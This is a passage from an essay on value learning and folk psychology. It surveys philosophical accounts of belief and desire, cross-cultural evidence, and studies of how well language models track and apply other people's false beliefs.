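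Writing is also behaviour, so no amount of it determines what people want, and the theorem still applies to a language model trained on it. The model learns to imitate the way people interpret each other, including their normative assumptions, which it can do without proof that those interpretations are correct. Anyone who relies on the model's answers therefore makes one large normative assumption, that what people write about each other's goals is roughly right, in place of many small ones.

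Armstrong had earlier imagined such an instruction, telling a machine to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. He did not think this would yield the right assumptions, but expected it to come closer than other approaches. It would also require a machine that already connects the words with the right things in the world. Ordinary writing covers much more of life than psychology research does, but it also contradicts itself more. Some writers would say that the dieter with the cake has shown what she really wants, and others that she has acted against it, so a machine that learns from both has to be told, or guess, which writers to believe.

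## How people explain one another, and how far they agree

A machine that learns how people interpret one another by studying their writing can learn only what the writing contains. The argument therefore depends on people sharing a folk psychology and expressing it in language. People can pass it on in words if it consists of general beliefs about minds, but if it is more like the skill of riding a bicycle, they could use it all day and write very little of it down.

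### Defining mental states by what they do

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, the philosopher David Lewis (1972) worked out how a language could contain folk psychology. Lewis begins with a detective in a country house who tells the guests that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they learn what they mean from the story, because X is whoever did what X does in it. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all those things, and no other three people did, then X is Plum.

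Lewis proposed to treat words such as "pain" and "belief" as names of this kind. In place of the detective's story, he collected the commonplaces about how mental states relate to what happens to people, to what people do, and to each other. He admitted only commonplaces that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows, because the meanings of words are common knowledge in the same way. Three are enough to show the method:

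1. Going without water for a long time tends to make a person thirsty.
2. A full glass of water in front of a person's open eyes tends to make them believe that there is water there.
3. A person who is thirsty and believes that there is water there tends to drink it.

Now replace "thirsty" with $x$ and "believes that there is water there" with $y$, and write $C(a, b)$ for "$a$ tends to cause $b$":

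$$\exists x\, \exists y\; [\, C(\text{no water}, x) \wedge C(\text{glass in view}, y) \wedge C(x \text{ and } y, \text{drinking}) \,]$$

In words, there are two states such that going without water tends to cause the first, a glass in view tends to cause the second, and the two together tend to cause drinking. This sentence contains no mental words. Thirst is whatever fills the role of $x$, and the belief is whatever fills the role of $y$. A physiologist who found two brain states with these causes and effects would have learned what thirst is, just as the guests learned who X was.

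The method defines "belief" and "desire" together. Thirst leads people to drink only if they believe there is water, and that belief leads them to drink only if they are thirsty. The circularity that Dennett accepted is harmless in a definition because both terms can be worked out at once, like the unknowns in simultaneous equations.

Three commonplaces are too few to single out thirst. Going without water also causes headaches, and people with headaches often drink water, so a headache could fill the role of $x$. Further commonplaces rule it out, for example that loud music causes headaches but not thirst. Some commonplaces may also be false, so Lewis required only that most of them hold, which here means any two of the three. If most of them were false, words like "thirst" would refer to nothing, so nobody would ever have been thirsty.

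Lewis told a story in which a prehistoric genius invented folk psychology as a theory. He called the story a myth, but took as a working hypothesis that mental words mean what they would mean if it were true. He said he had not tested this hypothesis, but offered one piece of evidence for it, that commonplaces about the mind sound true by definition.

If Lewis is right, anybody who fully understands a language's words for mental states has already learned its folk psychology. But people seldom write down what everyone knows. A novelist might write that a woman had walked all day in the sun and ran when she saw the well, without stating that thirsty people drink. That unstated commonplace explains why she ran, and a learner has to infer it from many such passages.

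### Inferring beliefs and goals from actions

Lewis's commonplaces have the form "tends with so-and-so probability", and cognitive scientists have since tried to fill in the probabilities. Their method, inverse planning, takes a model of how people plan and runs it backwards. The observer assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals given their beliefs, usually in the noisily rational way, and applies Bayes' rule to beliefs as well as goals:

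$$P(\text{belief}, \text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{belief}, \text{goal}) \times P(\text{belief}, \text{goal})$$

*Who Knows What* (2026) points out that this is especially useful when a sensible action rests on a false belief, as in Alice's trip for coffee.

Suppose a woman keeps plates in her left-hand kitchen cupboard and biscuits in the right-hand one. An observer thinks it 70% likely that she wants a biscuit and 30% likely that she wants a plate. The observer also thinks it 80% likely that she remembers which cupboard is which and 20% likely that she has mixed them up, and assumes that 90% of the time she opens the cupboard where she thinks what she wants is kept. She opens the left-hand cupboard. Then she looks at the plates, takes nothing, and opens the right-hand one. The observer would expect this second step from 90% of people who wanted a biscuit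 and 5% of people who wanted a plate.

| What she wants | Her memory of the cupboards | At first | After she opens the left one | After she moves to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a biscuit | correct | 56% | 14% | 29% |
| a biscuit | mixed up | 14% | 31% | 65% |
| a plate | correct | 24% | 53% | 6% |
| a plate | mixed up | 6% | 1% | under 1% |

After the first action, the observer's best guess is that she wants a plate. After the second, the observer is 94% sure that she wants a biscuit, and now thinks she had probably mixed up the cupboards when she got up. People make this kind of inference without noticing. But it depends on the assumed percentages, which act as the planner, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them as it does to any other planner.

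A model like this covers only one situation, in this case a kitchen. Psychologists have built many others, including one for a student choosing between food trucks and one for a person playing noughts and crosses. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) suggest that folk psychology resembles a small programming language in which people write such models as they need them. They observe that no single model is folk psychology itself, just as no single circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. Their example is an existing language called memo, whose basic words include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses".

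In one of their programs, Ali picks a bar by weighing its quality against how far he has to walk. Zoe wants to meet Ali but does not know which bar he will choose. The programmer writes "Zoe thinks", followed by a model of Ali's choice, and then has Zoe go where she expects to find him. A programmer might mistakenly send Zoe to whichever bar Ali actually chose. Memo rejects that program because Zoe does not know his choice. WebPPL, a more general probabilistic programming language, runs an equivalent program and gives a nearly 100% chance that the two meet.

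Chandra and colleagues argue that folk psychology consists of restrictions like this one on which stories about minds make sense. On this view, folk psychology is quite small. It includes the rule that people act on what they believe, but nothing about bars, walls or the rules of noughts and crosses, which are part of people's other knowledge. A machine could therefore have all of folk psychology and still misunderstand Ali because it did not know why people go to bars.

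### Sentences with "thinks", "might" and "must"

Inverse planning gives an observer probabilities, whereas people say things like "she thinks the key might be in box 3". Lance Ying, Tan Zhi-Xuan and their colleagues connected the two, first in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024). The paper gives what they call a functional role semantics for belief. As in Lewis's account, "believes" gets its meaning from how belief works together with goals and plans.

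*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extended this to a wider range of sentences. Its system first translates an English sentence into a formal language with terms for words such as "believes", "might" and "must". Each term sets a minimum for the probability that the person gives to a claim: 0.20 for "might", 0.30 for "may", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". Knowing something is defined as believing it and being right. The system then infers the person's beliefs by inverse planning and scores the sentence by how strongly the person's actions support it. With no evidence either way, the score is 0.5.

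To test the system, Ying and colleagues made 20 short animations of a player in a maze. The player wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be hidden in boxes. Forty-two people watched the animations and wrote sentences about what the player believed at the start and at the end. After exclusions, 469 sentences remained. Another 198 people rated how likely a selection of these sentences were to be true as the animations went on.

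In one animation, the player walks away from box 3, and both the raters and the system rate the statement "the player believes that box 3 is empty" as fairly likely. The player then opens box 2, finds nothing and turns back towards box 3. Ratings for the statement fall. They fall less for the claim that the player believed this at the start, because the player may have changed their mind, or may always have thought only that box 3 was less promising than box 2.

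Across all ratings, the system's scores correlated at 0.76 with people's average judgements. The correlation dropped to 0.40 when Ying and colleagues removed the assumption that the player plans ahead, for example by fetching a key first, and to 0.10 when they assumed that the player always knows where the keys are. So these raters judged sentences about belief by treating the player as someone who plans and can be wrong. GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken, reached 0.52 at best.

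The exact thresholds are less meaningful than they seem. To keep the calculation manageable, Ying and colleagues gave the player only coarse degrees of belief, built from thirds. A player who gives a claim a probability above two-thirds is therefore certain of it, so the experiment could not have distinguished a threshold of 0.75 for "believes" from one of 0.95 for "must". They also chose the thresholds to fit the ratings, although the system still did better than its cut-down versions when they chose unfavourable settings. For value learning, the larger gap is that all the sentences were about beliefs. The raters ticked boxes to show which gem the player wanted, so the experiment did not test how people use the word "wants".

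### Understanding people by imagining being them

Since the 1980s, a group of philosophers has denied that people need a theory to understand each other. Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman hold that people use themselves as a model of the person they want to understand, according to Stich and Nichols's *Folk Psychology*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the difference with an aeroplane. An engineer can predict how it will fly by applying aerodynamic theory to its specifications or by building a model and observing what it does. Everyone already has a mind of their own to use as a working model for predicting other people.

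In *Interpretation psychologized*, Goldman asked how ordinary interpreters reach their judgements. He later described three steps, which a chess player might use to predict an opponent's move. First, the player imagines having the opponent's goals and beliefs and lets their own decision-making run on them. Second, the player notices what they have "decided". Third, they attribute that decision to the opponent. Gordon thinks the second step is unnecessary. On his account, someone who wants to know what Tom believes about a dog imagines being Tom and asks what is true of the dog.

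If Goldman and Gordon are right, text may contain only the results of folk psychology. For example, someone imagines being in a friend's place, feels a twinge of shame, and writes "he must have been embarrassed". The sentence records the conclusion but not the process that produced it, which relied on a human mind that the machine does not have.

People often assume that others know what they themselves know, which gives some support to the simulation theory, since you would expect this mistake if people start from their own minds and fail to adjust enough. The theory is also compatible with the success of inverse planning. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) argues that the brain could explain an action by running its own planning system in reverse, without a separate theory of how planning works. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who developed inverse planning,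 granted in 2009 that this account would fit their data equally well.

For machines, the best reply starts from a concession by the simulation theorists themselves. Dennett had objected that simulation is theory in disguise. If I imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine depends on what I know about physics, and imagining being another person should be no different. Goldman and Jane Heal answered that people can simulate one another without a theory because they are alike, but agreed that a person simulating a bridge needs one. A machine that works very differently from a human brain is like the person simulating the bridge, so it needs information about people even if people can do without it.

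That information does not have to describe the process. An engineer with thousands of wind tunnel records could work out a good deal of aerodynamics, even if nobody had ever written down the theory. Similarly, text contains a vast number of situations paired with what somebody felt, wanted or did in them, and a learner can look for rules that reproduce the pairs. But text only covers situations that people have met or imagined. A person can still imagine being in a completely new situation, while a machine has to extend its rules and may do so wrongly.

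Heal's own view suggests that text is more complete than the objection assumes. If you want sushi and believe you can order it from a certain restaurant, I can work out what you will do by imagining the same want and belief. If you have taken an unfamiliar drug, imagination will not help me, and someone has to tell me what the drug does. People have to put into words exactly those things they cannot simulate, such as the effects of drugs and illnesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most researchers now expect some mixture of simulation and theory to be right.

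Gordon raises a different difficulty, which is that people usually explain actions by facts, without mentioning beliefs. They say that a woman stepped aside because there was a puddle. Saying "because she believed there was a puddle" suggests that there may not have been one. In a letter to Gordon, Saxe agreed that most everyday explanations work like this, and that people likewise mention what is good or valuable instead of what somebody desires. So the sentences that do mention beliefs and desires over-represent error, disagreement and surprise. A learner that relied on them would greatly overestimate how often people are wrong. It also has to infer from the puddle sentence that the woman saw the puddle and did not want wet feet.

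### What people seem to share

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has made the strongest claim for a common folk psychology. She and her colleagues argue that every language has words or phrases meaning "want", "think", "know" and "feel", and that these belong to a set of a few dozen basic meanings from which speakers build all the others. The set does not include "believe", which Wierzbicka treats as a more complicated idea that English happens to have a word for. This is awkward for philosophers who present belief and desire as the two universal parts of the mind.

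Other linguists dispute some cases, such as Kalam, a language of Papua New Guinea in which one verb covers knowing, thinking, seeing, hearing and feeling. Wierzbicka and her supporters reply that the verb has several distinct meanings, as English "see" does in "I see the house" and "I see your point". This reply may be correct, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since a linguist can always count a missing word as one sense of another word.

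Surveys avoid that problem by asking people about minds directly. In a study published in 2021, psychologists asked 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu simple questions, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. The researchers then looked at which abilities people tended to grant or deny together. In all five countries, both adults' and children's answers grouped abilities such as remembering together, separately from bodily sensations such as hunger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow* describes similar agreement about development. People in all six countries studied thought that children can perceive things before they can reflect on and evaluate them. Meng, one of the researchers, warned that six countries are too few to show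 that the view is universal.

There is also evidence from text, which a machine would learn from. In one model, people sort mental states along three dimensions: how rational or emotional a state is, how much it affects other people, and whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Most of the support for this model came from English speakers in the United States. In 2022 a team of researchers reported testing it on 163 million English-language tweets from 57 countries, billions of words from web pages in 17 languages, and writings from four historical societies spanning more than 2,000 years. The three dimensions described the relations between words for mental states in both the modern and historical texts.

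This is good evidence that part of folk psychology is both widely shared and present in text. But the dimensions, which place anger far from calm, are too coarse to show whether a person who shouts at a colleague was angry or only wanted to seem angry.

### Where people differ

Luhrmann (2021), in *Mind*, notes that all ethnographies describe people who think, feel, imagine and hope, but that societies differ over what thought can do and where the mind ends and the world begins. Angeline Lillard found many such differences when she reviewed anthropologists' reports in 1998. In some societies people regularly explain behaviour by spirits or by the situation, and in some they think it wrong or pointless to speculate about what is in another person's mind. People in the five-country survey also disagreed about emotions and social abilities, grouping them with the body in some places, with the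 mind in others, and in a third category elsewhere.

In a study published in 1984, Joan Miller asked Hindus in Mysore, India, and Americans in Chicago to describe good and bad things that people they knew had done, and to explain them. American adults more often referred to the person's character, and Indian adults to the person's circumstances and obligations. The difference was small among eight-year-olds and grew with age, so the children were apparently learning the local way of explaining people.

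One of the Indian stories was about a lawyer whose passenger fell from the back of his motorcycle and hit his head. The lawyer took the passenger to hospital and then went on to court, and the passenger died. Indian respondents tended to mention the lawyer's duty to be in court, while Americans who heard the same story tended to call him irresponsible.

Even if both groups agreed about what the lawyer believed and intended, they would draw different conclusions about what he wanted. If he left because he was irresponsible, he cared little about the passenger, but if he left because of his duty, he may have cared a great deal and wished he could stay. A machine would therefore infer different reward functions for the lawyer depending on which kind of explanation it learned from.

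People also differ over how much intentions matter. In 2016, Clark Barrett and colleagues compared moral judgements in ten societies. Eight were small traditional communities of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, and the others were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. Participants judged stories in which someone did something harmful, such as taking another person's belongings, either on purpose or by accident. People in every society took intentions and excuses into account to some degree, but the amount varied widely. It was large in Los Angeles and small on the Fijian island of Yasawa. People on Yasawa may see the difference between an accident and a theft but think it matters less, so the result does not show that they cannot tell the two apart.

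The evidence supports a shared core, in which people think, know, want and feel, and act accordingly. People differ on other matters, including how far an action reveals character and how much an excuse reduces blame. They also differ on many normative assumptions, which makes value learning harder. The core is enough to understand that a dieter wants both to eat cake and to lose weight, but deciding which of these is the lapse takes further assumptions, and people who share the core can disagree about them. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for the concepts of folk psychology, but much less so for the judgements people make with them. A machine would need to learn whose judgements it is using, and the natural choice is those of the person it is helping.

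### Whether folk psychology needs to be true

People could agree about how minds work and all be wrong, and the philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that they probably are. He judged folk psychology as he would any other theory and concluded that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, learning, mental illness or how someone catches a ball. He also argued that it has hardly progressed since the ancient Greeks, that its scope has shrunk because people no longer explain the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them, and that it fits badly with what biology and physics have found about the body. He expected neuroscience to replace explanations based on beliefs and desires, as chemistry replaced the alchemists' explanations based on essences.

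Folk psychology could fail to explain sleep and still be right about why somebody went to the kitchen, so the first complaint is weaker than it looks. The lack of progress may even help a value learner. If modern audiences can follow what the characters in a Greek play want, then writers across many centuries have described people in roughly the same terms. Simulation theorists answer more radically that people have no tacit theory of mind. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that, if so, there is no basis for disputing whether that theory is false. But the worry remains, because simulation can also give wrong answers.

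Dennett's claim that beliefs and desires are real patterns also answers Churchland, because it holds whatever the brain turns out to be like. In 1991 Dennett gave a test for when a pattern is real, which is that there must be some description of the data shorter than listing every detail. Dennett illustrated this with printed black bars partly hidden by random dots. Suppose that an image has 1,000 squares, each black or white, arranged in stripes, and that somebody flips some of the squares at random. Listing every square takes 1,000 bits. The alternative is to say "stripes, except for these squares". If a proportion $p$ of the squares is wrong, listing the exceptions takes about

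$$1000 \times [\, -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p) \,]$$

bits, plus a few for the stripes. That comes to about 470 bits when 10% of the squares are wrong and 810 when 25% are. At 50% it comes to 1,000, which saves nothing, and the pattern is gone. By this test, folk psychology can be wrong quite often and still describe something real.

The philosopher Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, explains what such a pattern adds to a chemical explanation. An animal that wants food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. No single mechanism covers all these cases and only these, but the explanation "it does what it thinks will get it food" does. An observer can therefore predict that the animal will go after a rabbit without knowing which muscles it will use. Bennett thinks this justifies talk of beliefs and wants only where no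 single mechanism explains the same behaviour, which excludes thermostats.

Beliefs as Dennett defines them are not quite the ones that people talk about, however. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) discusses Dennett's earlier work, which called beliefs "idealized fictions" useful for predicting action. In one of the paper's examples, two robots behave just like a woman called Mary. One has inner processes like hers, and the other runs on a quite different program. Dennett would attribute the same beliefs and desires to all three. Stich explains that Dennett wanted to keep the parts of folk psychology that science could use and discard the rest. Dennett granted that an anthropologist might study all of it, mistakes included, because even if it is a myth, "it is a myth we live in".

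A value learner needs some of what Dennett would discard, because people use the everyday concept, contradictions included, when they ask for what they want. A machine that had only the tidied version might misunderstand them. Folk psychology is useful for this purpose if people share it, even where it is mistaken. A doctor who thinks a patient's idea of "nerves" is medically wrong still has to know what the patient means by it.

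In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often misreport why they do things. In one experiment, they laid four identical pairs of stockings in a row and asked shoppers which was the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

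The shoppers may have been less mistaken than this suggests. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse, then position mattered only because it set the order. But Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation. They concluded that people often infer their own reasons from shared ideas about which reasons are plausible, without observing the actual cause.

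People can share a folk psychology that is wrong, which is a problem for anyone who says it only needs to be shared. If a shopper mistakenly said she chose stockings for their quality, a machine that had learned folk psychology perfectly would accept her explanation, as her friends would, and might then buy her expensive stockings. Their agreement would not reveal the mistake, because they would all be making it for the same reason.

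Value learning therefore needs folk psychology to be partly true. People must have reasonably stable wants that show up across many of their choices, and what they say must be some guide to those wants. The brain need not contain separate beliefs and desires, since Mary and both robots could be helped in the same way. Lewis's point about names implies that if nothing in people came close to filling the role of wanting, a machine told to give them what they want would have nothing to aim at. Dennett's test makes that unlikely, because people predict each other too well for there to be no pattern. But Dennett also accepted that two observers could attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person, each making different errors, and that no further fact might settle which of them was right.

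## What models trained on text learn about belief and desire

Understanding people involves several abilities, and a language model could learn some of them without the others. Suppose Anna has left for the station and her train has just been cancelled. A friend who hears the news might do any of the following:

- Talking: say something fitting about her state of mind, such as "she'll be so annoyed".
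- Tracking: keep in mind that Anna does not know yet and still thinks she is catching the 8:15.
- Applying: use this to predict that she will wait on the platform, or to decide to ring her.

Complaints about annoyance often follow cancelled trains in writing, so a machine could produce the remark without representing Anna at all. This is why Steiner warned that a machine can converse decently without modelling anybody as an agent. In *The artificial intentional stance*, Steiner added that a model of humans is useless unless it affects the machine's planning, so the rest of the system must be able to access "what the humans want" and act on it. Premise 3, that training on text recovers people's assumptions about each other, therefore needs evidence about both tracking and applying.

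Researchers used to put folk psychology into machines by hand. The computer scientist Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs wrote it out in formal logic in a 2017 book, with about 1,400 axioms on topics such as memory, goals, plans and emotions. In 2018 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues had people label short stories line by line with each character's motives and emotions, partly using psychologists' lists of basic needs and feelings. Anyone can inspect the results of this work, but somebody has to think of every axiom or pay for every label. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how methods that learned from data overtook expert-designed methods as computing power grew, and how developers moved from carefully annotated datasets to enormous collections of unlabelled text from the internet.

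### How predicting words could teach belief tracking

During training, a language model reads part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (usually a word or part of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability, without anyone telling the model what any character believes.

In an example story, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge, then goes out for snacks. The final sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model has to predict the next word.

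| Event | Where the wine is | Where David thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| David stores the wine | garage | garage |
| David goes out | garage | garage |
| Marta moves the wine | fridge | garage |
| David comes home | fridge | garage |

Psychologists call this a false-belief task and have used such tasks since 1983 to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong. Counting words does not solve it, because the story mentions the garage and the fridge twice each. A model that chose the more recently mentioned place would answer "fridge", as would a model that kept track only of the wine. To predict "garage", a model has to track the last two columns separately or find a shortcut that has the same effect.

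Training rewards it for doing so. The penalty for each word is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that stories like this continue with "garage" 90% of the time and "fridge" 10% of the time. A model that favours the latest location, giving "garage" 30% and "fridge" 70%, has an average penalty of

$$-(0.9 \log_2 0.3 + 0.1 \log_2 0.7) \approx 1.61 \text{ bits}$$

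A model that gives the two options 90% and 10% has an average penalty of 0.47 bits. But it saves over a bit on only one word. Knowing what David believes doesn't help predict that he goes out to get "snacks", so the model has to learn to use characters' beliefs gradually, from many farces, crime novels and apologies.

A model can get most of the same reward with a shortcut such as "If somebody leaves and comes back, name the first place." This rule gives the right answer for David, but it would fail if Marta had texted him about the fridge.

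The verb is also a clue. Writers use "knows" only for what they take to be true, so "David knows the wine is in the" could continue only with "fridge", and only in a version where David has found out. "Thinks" can introduce a true or a false belief, but it hints that David may be mistaken, because a writer who considered him right could have chosen "knows". Linguists call this kind of hint an anti-presupposition. A model could learn this one from how often "thinks" introduces something false, without tracking what David saw. Robert Gordon observed that people mostly mention beliefs when there is some doubt about them, which suggests that text contains plenty of examples.

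### Forty-one models and 192 passages

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used the wine story and 11 others to measure how well language statistics can account for people's false-belief reasoning. Each story had 16 versions, for 192 passages in all. The character either saw the object being moved or was absent. The last sentence either used a verb such as "thinks" or described where the character went to look. They also varied which location was mentioned first and which was mentioned last, so that a model could not do well by always repeating the first or the last one.

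They tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. For each passage they compared the probabilities of the two locations:

$$\text{log odds} = \log P(\text{garage}) - \log P(\text{fridge})$$

A model that tracks David's belief should give positive log odds if he missed the move and negative log odds if he saw it. The log odds reliably shifted in the right direction in 14 of the 41 models (34%). The best models chose the correct location in 74.5% of passages. The average across models was 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. In an earlier experiment, 613 people each completed one of the same passages, and 82.7% answered correctly.

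Models scored about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in size. After accounting for size, neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions made a reliable difference. Posing the problem as a question raised the instruction-trained models' average only from 59.4% to 62%.

Trott and colleagues also asked whether any model could fully account for people's answers. If people relied only on regularities that a model had learned, then knowing whether David had seen the move would not improve predictions of their answers based on the model's log odds for each passage. Knowing this improved the predictions for all 41 models. The model whose log odds best matched people's answers explained 26% of the variation between passages.

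Both people and models were more likely to name the original location after "thinks" than after "looks in", and the size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. David's absence, however, had a larger effect on people than on any model. This suggests that the models matched people on a habit of word use but were less sensitive to who had seen what.

Text may still contain the information these models missed. They are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a better learner might extract more from the same documents. The improvement with model size suggests this, although none of seven additional models, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored above 73.4%. The comparison shows that people learn more efficiently, since the models had read vastly more words than anyone hears in a lifetime. That matters to psychologists who want to know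 how children learn about minds, but a value learner can be inefficient if it eventually learns the same things.

Some failures on these tasks have little to do with beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 test in which Tomer Ullman altered another classic story. In the original, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person still couldn't see the popcorn. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors disappeared when the story included the fact that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, so the errors were apparently about the bag. If folk psychology is as small as Chandra and colleagues suggest, many apparent failures to understand people will be failures to understand the things around them.

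### False beliefs and false photographs

Correct answers do not show how a model reached them. It might have memorised the pattern of false-belief stories, which are common in its training text. It might instead have developed machinery for "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states, or be using machinery that also serves other purposes. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tried to find out by intervening inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with some checks on a second model, Gemma-2-27B-it.

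Sahin and colleagues compared three tasks:

- Belief: Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- Photograph: somebody photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- Code: a Python program makes a copy of a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In all three tasks, a record of the world has gone out of date, but only Alice has a mind. Each task also had a version in which the record stayed up to date. In these versions, Alice sees Bob move the truck, the photographer comes after the move, or the program gives the same list a second name instead of copying it, so both names reflect the change. Psychologists have long used false photographs as a comparison because one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to photographs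 with the same content.

Qwen has 1,920 attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the one the model is working on. Sahin and colleagues recorded a head's output at the end of one prompt and substituted it for the same head's output in a matching prompt. If the model's answer moved in the predicted direction, that head carried the relevant information. They repeated this for every head to find which ones mattered for each task.

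Two largely separate groups of heads emerged. Heads in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48 detected whether the record differed from the world, and heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. When the researchers changed both things at once, the sum of the two separate profiles correlated at 0.98 with the combined profile. The profile for detecting outdated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the one for photographs and at 0.87 with the one for code.

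A stronger test used 22 of the detecting heads. Sahin and colleagues measured how the heads' output differed between outdated and current photographs, then added that difference while the model processed text about people. This moved the model's answers by 23.2 units on its internal preference scale, compared with 20.9 for the difference taken from belief stories and 15.6 for the one from code. The transfer was weaker in other directions. The difference from belief stories had 68% of the effect of the photographs' own difference when applied to photographs, and only 36% of the effect of code's own when applied to code.

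Qwen therefore predicts where Alice will go partly by using a mechanism that detects outdated records, whoever or whatever holds them. A memorised story pattern is an unlikely explanation, since the same mechanism is used for Python programs, which don't involve Alice. The experiment does not rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs, because it intervened at the end of each prompt, when the model may already have inferred that Alice had driven away and could not see the truck move. Any change to the scene makes a photograph out of date, but it makes a person's belief out of date only if they miss the change. Sahin and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues that found a signal in similar stories for whether one character can observe another's actions. This signal controls whether a change is included in the first character's belief.

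The stories were also simple, with three templates and one change of belief each. When Sclar and colleagues searched automatically for stories that models find hard, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to 0%. Low scores are expected from a search for failures, and adults sometimes fail altered versions too, but nobody yet knows whether the mechanism in Qwen works on harder stories.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

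*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that can track what people know can also apply it. It uses 1,147 two-sentence stories about things that people cannot see, each approved by three human annotators. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside and walks to the supermarket cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

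| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |

Scores so far below 50% mean the models were not guessing. All but GPT-3.5 usually recognised that Mary did not know about the mould, yet usually predicted that she would report it. In a later version of the study, GPT-5 was over 95% accurate about awareness but at least 30 points less accurate at predicting behaviour. An early model that reasons before it answers, o1-preview, predicted behaviour best, with 84.1% accuracy.

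These errors may come from what models learn from stories. Writers rarely mention mould unless somebody is about to find it, so "she reports the mould" may be a good guess at the next line of a story even though it is a bad guess at what a shopper would do. If so, the model has learned about plots as well as people, and does not automatically distinguish between them.

Models close much of the gap when given help with the question. *Applying theory of mind*, from Ai2, the institute behind the study, reports that reminding GPT-4o of the character's mental state and asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on questions about behaviour from 49.5% to 93.5%, and on questions about reasonableness from 15.3% to 94.7%. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether such gains mean that the models have the relevant knowledge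 but fail to use it, or that they lack some of the reasoning that connects beliefs to behaviour and the reminder supplies it.

In tests by Saxena and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Giving the model examples of answered questions from related stories instead raised it to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy in judging reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had a single understanding of Mary that it failed to use, helping it use that understanding should have improved both. The researchers conclude that the models can do better than they normally do, but that this does not prove they already had the knowledge.

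The size of the gap varies between sets of stories. On another set it ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero, and on a third, Qwen-2.5-7B did better at applying than at recognising. Results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. The same small Qwen model averaged 41.7% on *SimpleToM* when Gu and colleagues tested it and 69.4% when Saxena and colleagues did, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

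Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than similar models without that training, and that they improved when the researchers limited how long they could reason.

### Playing against an opponent

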